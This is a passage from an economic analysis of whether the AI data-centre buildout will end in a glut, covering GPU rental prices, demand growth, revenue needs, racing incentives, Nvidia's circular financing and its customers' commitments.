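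To compare these rents roughly with the break-even return, suppose an H100 and its share of the building and networking cost $50,000 new, and running it costs $3,000 a year. If a customer rents it around the clock at $1.70 an hour, it earns about $11,900 a year after running costs, or 24% of the $50,000, which is close to the 25% break-even return used earlier. At $2.74, the price of actual transactions in mid-October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), it earns 42%. On these assumptions, the market went from roughly balanced to clearly short of capacity within a year, and it could presumably go back as quickly.

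The price data are rough. The same article gives a median advertised rent of $3.53, almost 30% above the transaction price. Weekly changes are even less informative. In the last week of November, the implied rent fell 5.7% for the B300, a recent chip, but rose 4.7% for the slightly older B200 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

Some of the shortage may also come from customers holding on to chips they aren't using. SemiAnalysis found that customers who had secured chips for immediate hire would not give them up, even after prices rose. *The AI Investment Cycle* adds that companies outside the cloud business often use well under half of their AI chips' capacity. If rents started to fall, these customers would have less reason to hoard, and the chips they released would push rents down further.

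High rents today don't rule out a glut later. In the worked example of the delay equation, capacity earned more than its full cost until the period just before the glut. Sites that companies start now will mostly open in 2028 or 2029, so we can't tell from current rents whether those sites will find customers.

### Whether demand keeps up

AI companies usually charge by the token, which is roughly a word or less of text. Kress said in November that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, while the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, had risen 3.5-fold in three months. Even if the whole price fall had come in those three months, spending through OpenRouter would have risen by about 40%. But OpenRouter is only one service and may have taken customers from others.

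Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if each chip produces more tokens, for example because of better software. Sellers may also be accepting lower margins, in which case rents couldn't keep rising for long.

Broader figures also show very fast growth. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from AI services rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Google processed about 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as in May 2024, although it doesn't charge for all of them.

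The world's AI compute has been more than doubling every year, and the price of renting it has still gone up, so the amount that customers want at a given price must have grown even faster. Strong demand feedback could explain this, but demand might have grown almost as fast without the extra chips, because companies were still learning to use models they already had. Measuring the feedback would require a case where capacity rose for reasons unrelated to demand, and such cases are rare in a boom.

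The feedback is easier to see inside the labs, where better AI is increasing demand for research compute. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But this use doesn't bring in revenue, so it depends on investors being willing to keep paying for it.

Adoption may be slower at other companies. *The AI Investment Cycle* argues that it is limited mainly by how fast organisations can change the way they work. Such a limit would delay the demand that new capacity creates, and in the delay equation a lag of three periods was enough to remove the protection that feedback gave.

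### How much revenue the new data centres need

Warren and Gildea, who write for the research newsletter Exponential View, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

Revenue growing at 64% a year would be 2.7 times as high after two years. The yearly cost must therefore reach about 3.8 times its present level (2.7 × 1.43), nearly doubling each year. The table shows what share of that cost revenue would cover at other growth rates.

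| Yearly growth of revenue | Share of cost covered after two years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 149% |

Growth of 40% a year would leave more than a quarter of the cost uncovered. Current growth is much faster. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October, although chip sales measure what companies are building, while the table is about what they earn from it.

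*The AI Investment Cycle* gives a much bleaker estimate. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta invested about $560 billion in AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025, but earned only about $35 billion in revenue specifically from AI. At a break-even return of 25%, that infrastructure would have to earn $140 billion a year after running costs. Fast growth in 2026 explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Definitions probably explain much of the rest, since some of the $560 billion paid for unopened data centres, and the companies also use AI in products such as search and advertising.

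The 143% may also overstate how much final customers are paying. It probably includes rent from AI labs, which pay part of that rent with investors' money. *The AI Investment Cycle* cites an analysis in which outside funding pays for 75% of OpenAI's operating costs. If investors became less willing to fund labs, cloud companies would therefore lose revenue, even if the public used AI as much as before.

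Kress's own figures show how large the market might have to be. Her example was an AI data centre that can draw one gigawatt of power and takes in almost $50 billion a year. Morgan Stanley expects 51 gigawatts of new data centres to start up in 2027, according to an analysis that MacCarthy cites. If each gigawatt earned as much as in Kress's example, customers would have to spend an extra $2.5 trillion a year. Not all of these data centres are for AI, and many could break even on far less, but most of them can't expect to earn what Kress described.

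### Forecasting, racing or extrapolating

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the most favourable view of investors, that they know what they are doing, and works out what they must be expecting. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from about $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the study uses forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027.

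In their model, the amount of capital K that AI firms want is

K = z × [α × Ω / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

Here z is productivity in the AI sector, α is capital's share of income, r is the return investors require, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Ω is an allowance for the chance that productivity will jump again. If nothing else changes, capital K is proportional to z, so firms that want 2.7 times as much capital must expect 2.7 times the productivity. The model needs a productivity jump of about that size to match the investment forecast for 2027.

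Wachter and Wachter then add two years, each with a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. If both jumps occurred, productivity in the AI sector would be about 20 times its starting level. Depending on how many jumps occur, the economy grows by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points in total by 2030.

This method can't detect overbuilding, because it assumes that the last dollar of investment breaks even. Suppose firms built for a 2.7-fold rise in productivity and the true rise was 1.8-fold. Capacity would be 50% above its break-even level, but the calculation would still give 2.7. The study shows how large a rise in productivity the spending needs to break even. It also relies on estimates of spending in 2027, since none of the five companies had published a formal spending plan for that year.

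*The AI Investment Cycle* describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The made-up profits below show how this could work for two firms.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 10 | −20 |
| Firm builds | 15 | −5 |

Each firm is better off building whatever its rival does, so both build and each loses 5, although each could have earned 10 if both had held back. This result depends on the loss of 20 to a firm that holds back while its rival builds. If that loss were only 3, a firm would do better to hold back when its rival builds. Cloud companies with profitable businesses outside AI may be closer to this case than AI labs are.

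There is less direct evidence that AI investors extrapolate. Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for its next fiscal year from 70% to about 75% after a record quarter, which is what an extrapolator would do. But Kress said the company had considered how long its customers' demand would last, whether they had the money, and whether their data centres would be ready, which is more careful than projecting recent sales. These checks still may not protect Nvidia against competition neglect, because each project can look sound on its own even when total investment is too large.

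The three explanations differ mainly in what happens once returns fall. Extrapolators would soon cut spending, while investors with good forecasts would cut it only if their view of the future changed. Racing firms would keep building for as long as they could raise the money, so a race could enlarge the glut and delay the bust.

### Who is paying

For several years, most of the money came from companies that could easily afford it. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they are using up their spare cash. *The AI Investment Cycle* cites a projection by the research firm CreditSights that their capital spending in 2025–2026 would take 94% of their operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks. If spending exceeds that cash flow, they have to borrow, pay shareholders less or slow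 down.

Customers with weaker finances are becoming more important. About half of Nvidia's data-centre business now comes from buyers other than the largest cloud companies, according to its CFO (Estrada, 2026). In the quarter to July, Nvidia's sales to these other buyers rose by 25%, compared with 13% for the largest cloud companies, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Over the same quarter, the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia also held $101 billion of shares in start-ups and smaller cloud companies that buy its chips.

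Some of these smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, can borrow only with Nvidia's help. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia satisfies the banks by promising to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity. In return, Nvidia gets part of the rent above that minimum. Kress stressed that Nvidia isn't making loans and that outside lenders judge every deal on its merits. But Nvidia's promise reduces the lenders' risk, so their willingness to lend is weaker evidence that they believe in the project.

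The Ohio guarantee is similar. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that it covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. It takes effect one building at a time, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. In a glut, the guarantee would cost Nvidia most when it was least able to pay, because the buildings would lose value just as its chip sales were falling.

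Deals like these are often called circular, because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. *The AI Investment Cycle* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that they could provide up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027. The rest would come from customers who pay with their own money or money raised elsewhere. Circular deals therefore don't explain the boom, but they could make a bust spread faster. If a customer got into trouble, Nvidia would lose a sale, have to pay out on a guarantee, and lose the value of its shares in that customer.

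### Which orders companies can still cancel

Warren and Gildea note that customers can still cut chip orders that Nvidia hasn't delivered. Such cuts would make a glut smaller but the fall in investment more sudden. Britain's railway companies did much the same when they abandoned planned lines in the 1840s.

Other commitments are harder to escape. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the coming decade, and according to a Reuters report that MacCarthy links to, most of this rests on deals it can't cancel. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than twice as much as nine months earlier. Wachter and Wachter report that these leases will begin at various dates up to 2031. Such contracts would keep spending up for a while after returns fell, which would delay the bust but also keep adding capacity during the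 glut.

Nvidia is exposed through its commitments to both suppliers and customers, which Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts at $540 billion in total. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion in the autumn, mainly for memory chips. Nvidia's cost of goods sold is now about $29 billion a quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at the present rate, though less if sales grow as Nvidia expects. If customers cancelled orders, Nvidia might still have to pay for the memory. It would then have good reason to cut prices and keep shipping, which would prolong the glut.

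### The case for a glut and the case against

Wang and Chen tried to settle whether AI was in a bubble in May 2026 by combining several methods, since none is reliable alone. They first sort companies by how much their value depends on AI. Then they compare each asset's price P with an estimate F of what its future cash flows are worth, using the measure

residual exuberance = ln(P) − ln(F)

A share priced at 150 with an estimated value of 100 scores 0.41. The gap could mean that buyers are too optimistic or that the estimate leaves out something valuable. Wang and Chen therefore add statistical tests for explosive price growth, including one for faster-than-exponential growth with increasingly rapid swings. They also look at news hype, how many new shares companies are selling, and whether capital spending is likely to pay for itself.

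The paper concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". The bubble-like parts are highly valued private AI labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. The largest public infrastructure companies are better supported by revenue. The paper calls its empirical design illustrative, so its conclusion is better read as an informed judgement than as a test result. Most of its methods concern asset prices, and only the check on capital spending bears directly on overbuilt capacity.

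MacCarthy accepts that data centres are scarce today but argues that the shortage will give way to a glut. Investors put money where they expect to earn the most, and nobody is responsible for matching the total to demand. MacCarthy sees the same pattern in railroads and internet infrastructure, and expects the contraction to damage the whole economy. The cobweb model would support this argument if investors ignored one another's plans, but a pattern from other industries can't show when the supply of data centres will exceed demand.

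The strongest argument against a glut is that demand is still growing faster than supply. In the Morgan Stanley analysis, global demand for data-centre capacity reaches 56 gigawatts in 2027 and 86 in 2028, while supply reaches only 51 and 68. Bank of America projected in the spring that demand would exceed supply through 2029 (Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). Political opposition may also limit supply. Texas and New York have halted new AI data centres, and developers have cancelled projects worth $260 billion this year. SemiAnalysis still expects capacity to double in 2027.

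Opposition could protect investors from overbuilding, but it could also hurt them. Taiwan's main share index fell by a record number of points in November because of uncertainty about American data-centre policy, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

The forecasts of a shortage depend on accurate estimates of demand, and a shortage makes demand look larger than it is. MacCarthy describes "phantom" data centres, which arise when developers request the same power from several utilities. New rules have begun to remove these from the waiting lists. The shortage that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027 and 2028 combined would disappear if demand were 16% lower than forecast. Analysts have recently made larger errors in this industry. In both 2024 and 2025, they expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to grow by about 20%, but it grew by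 more than 50%.
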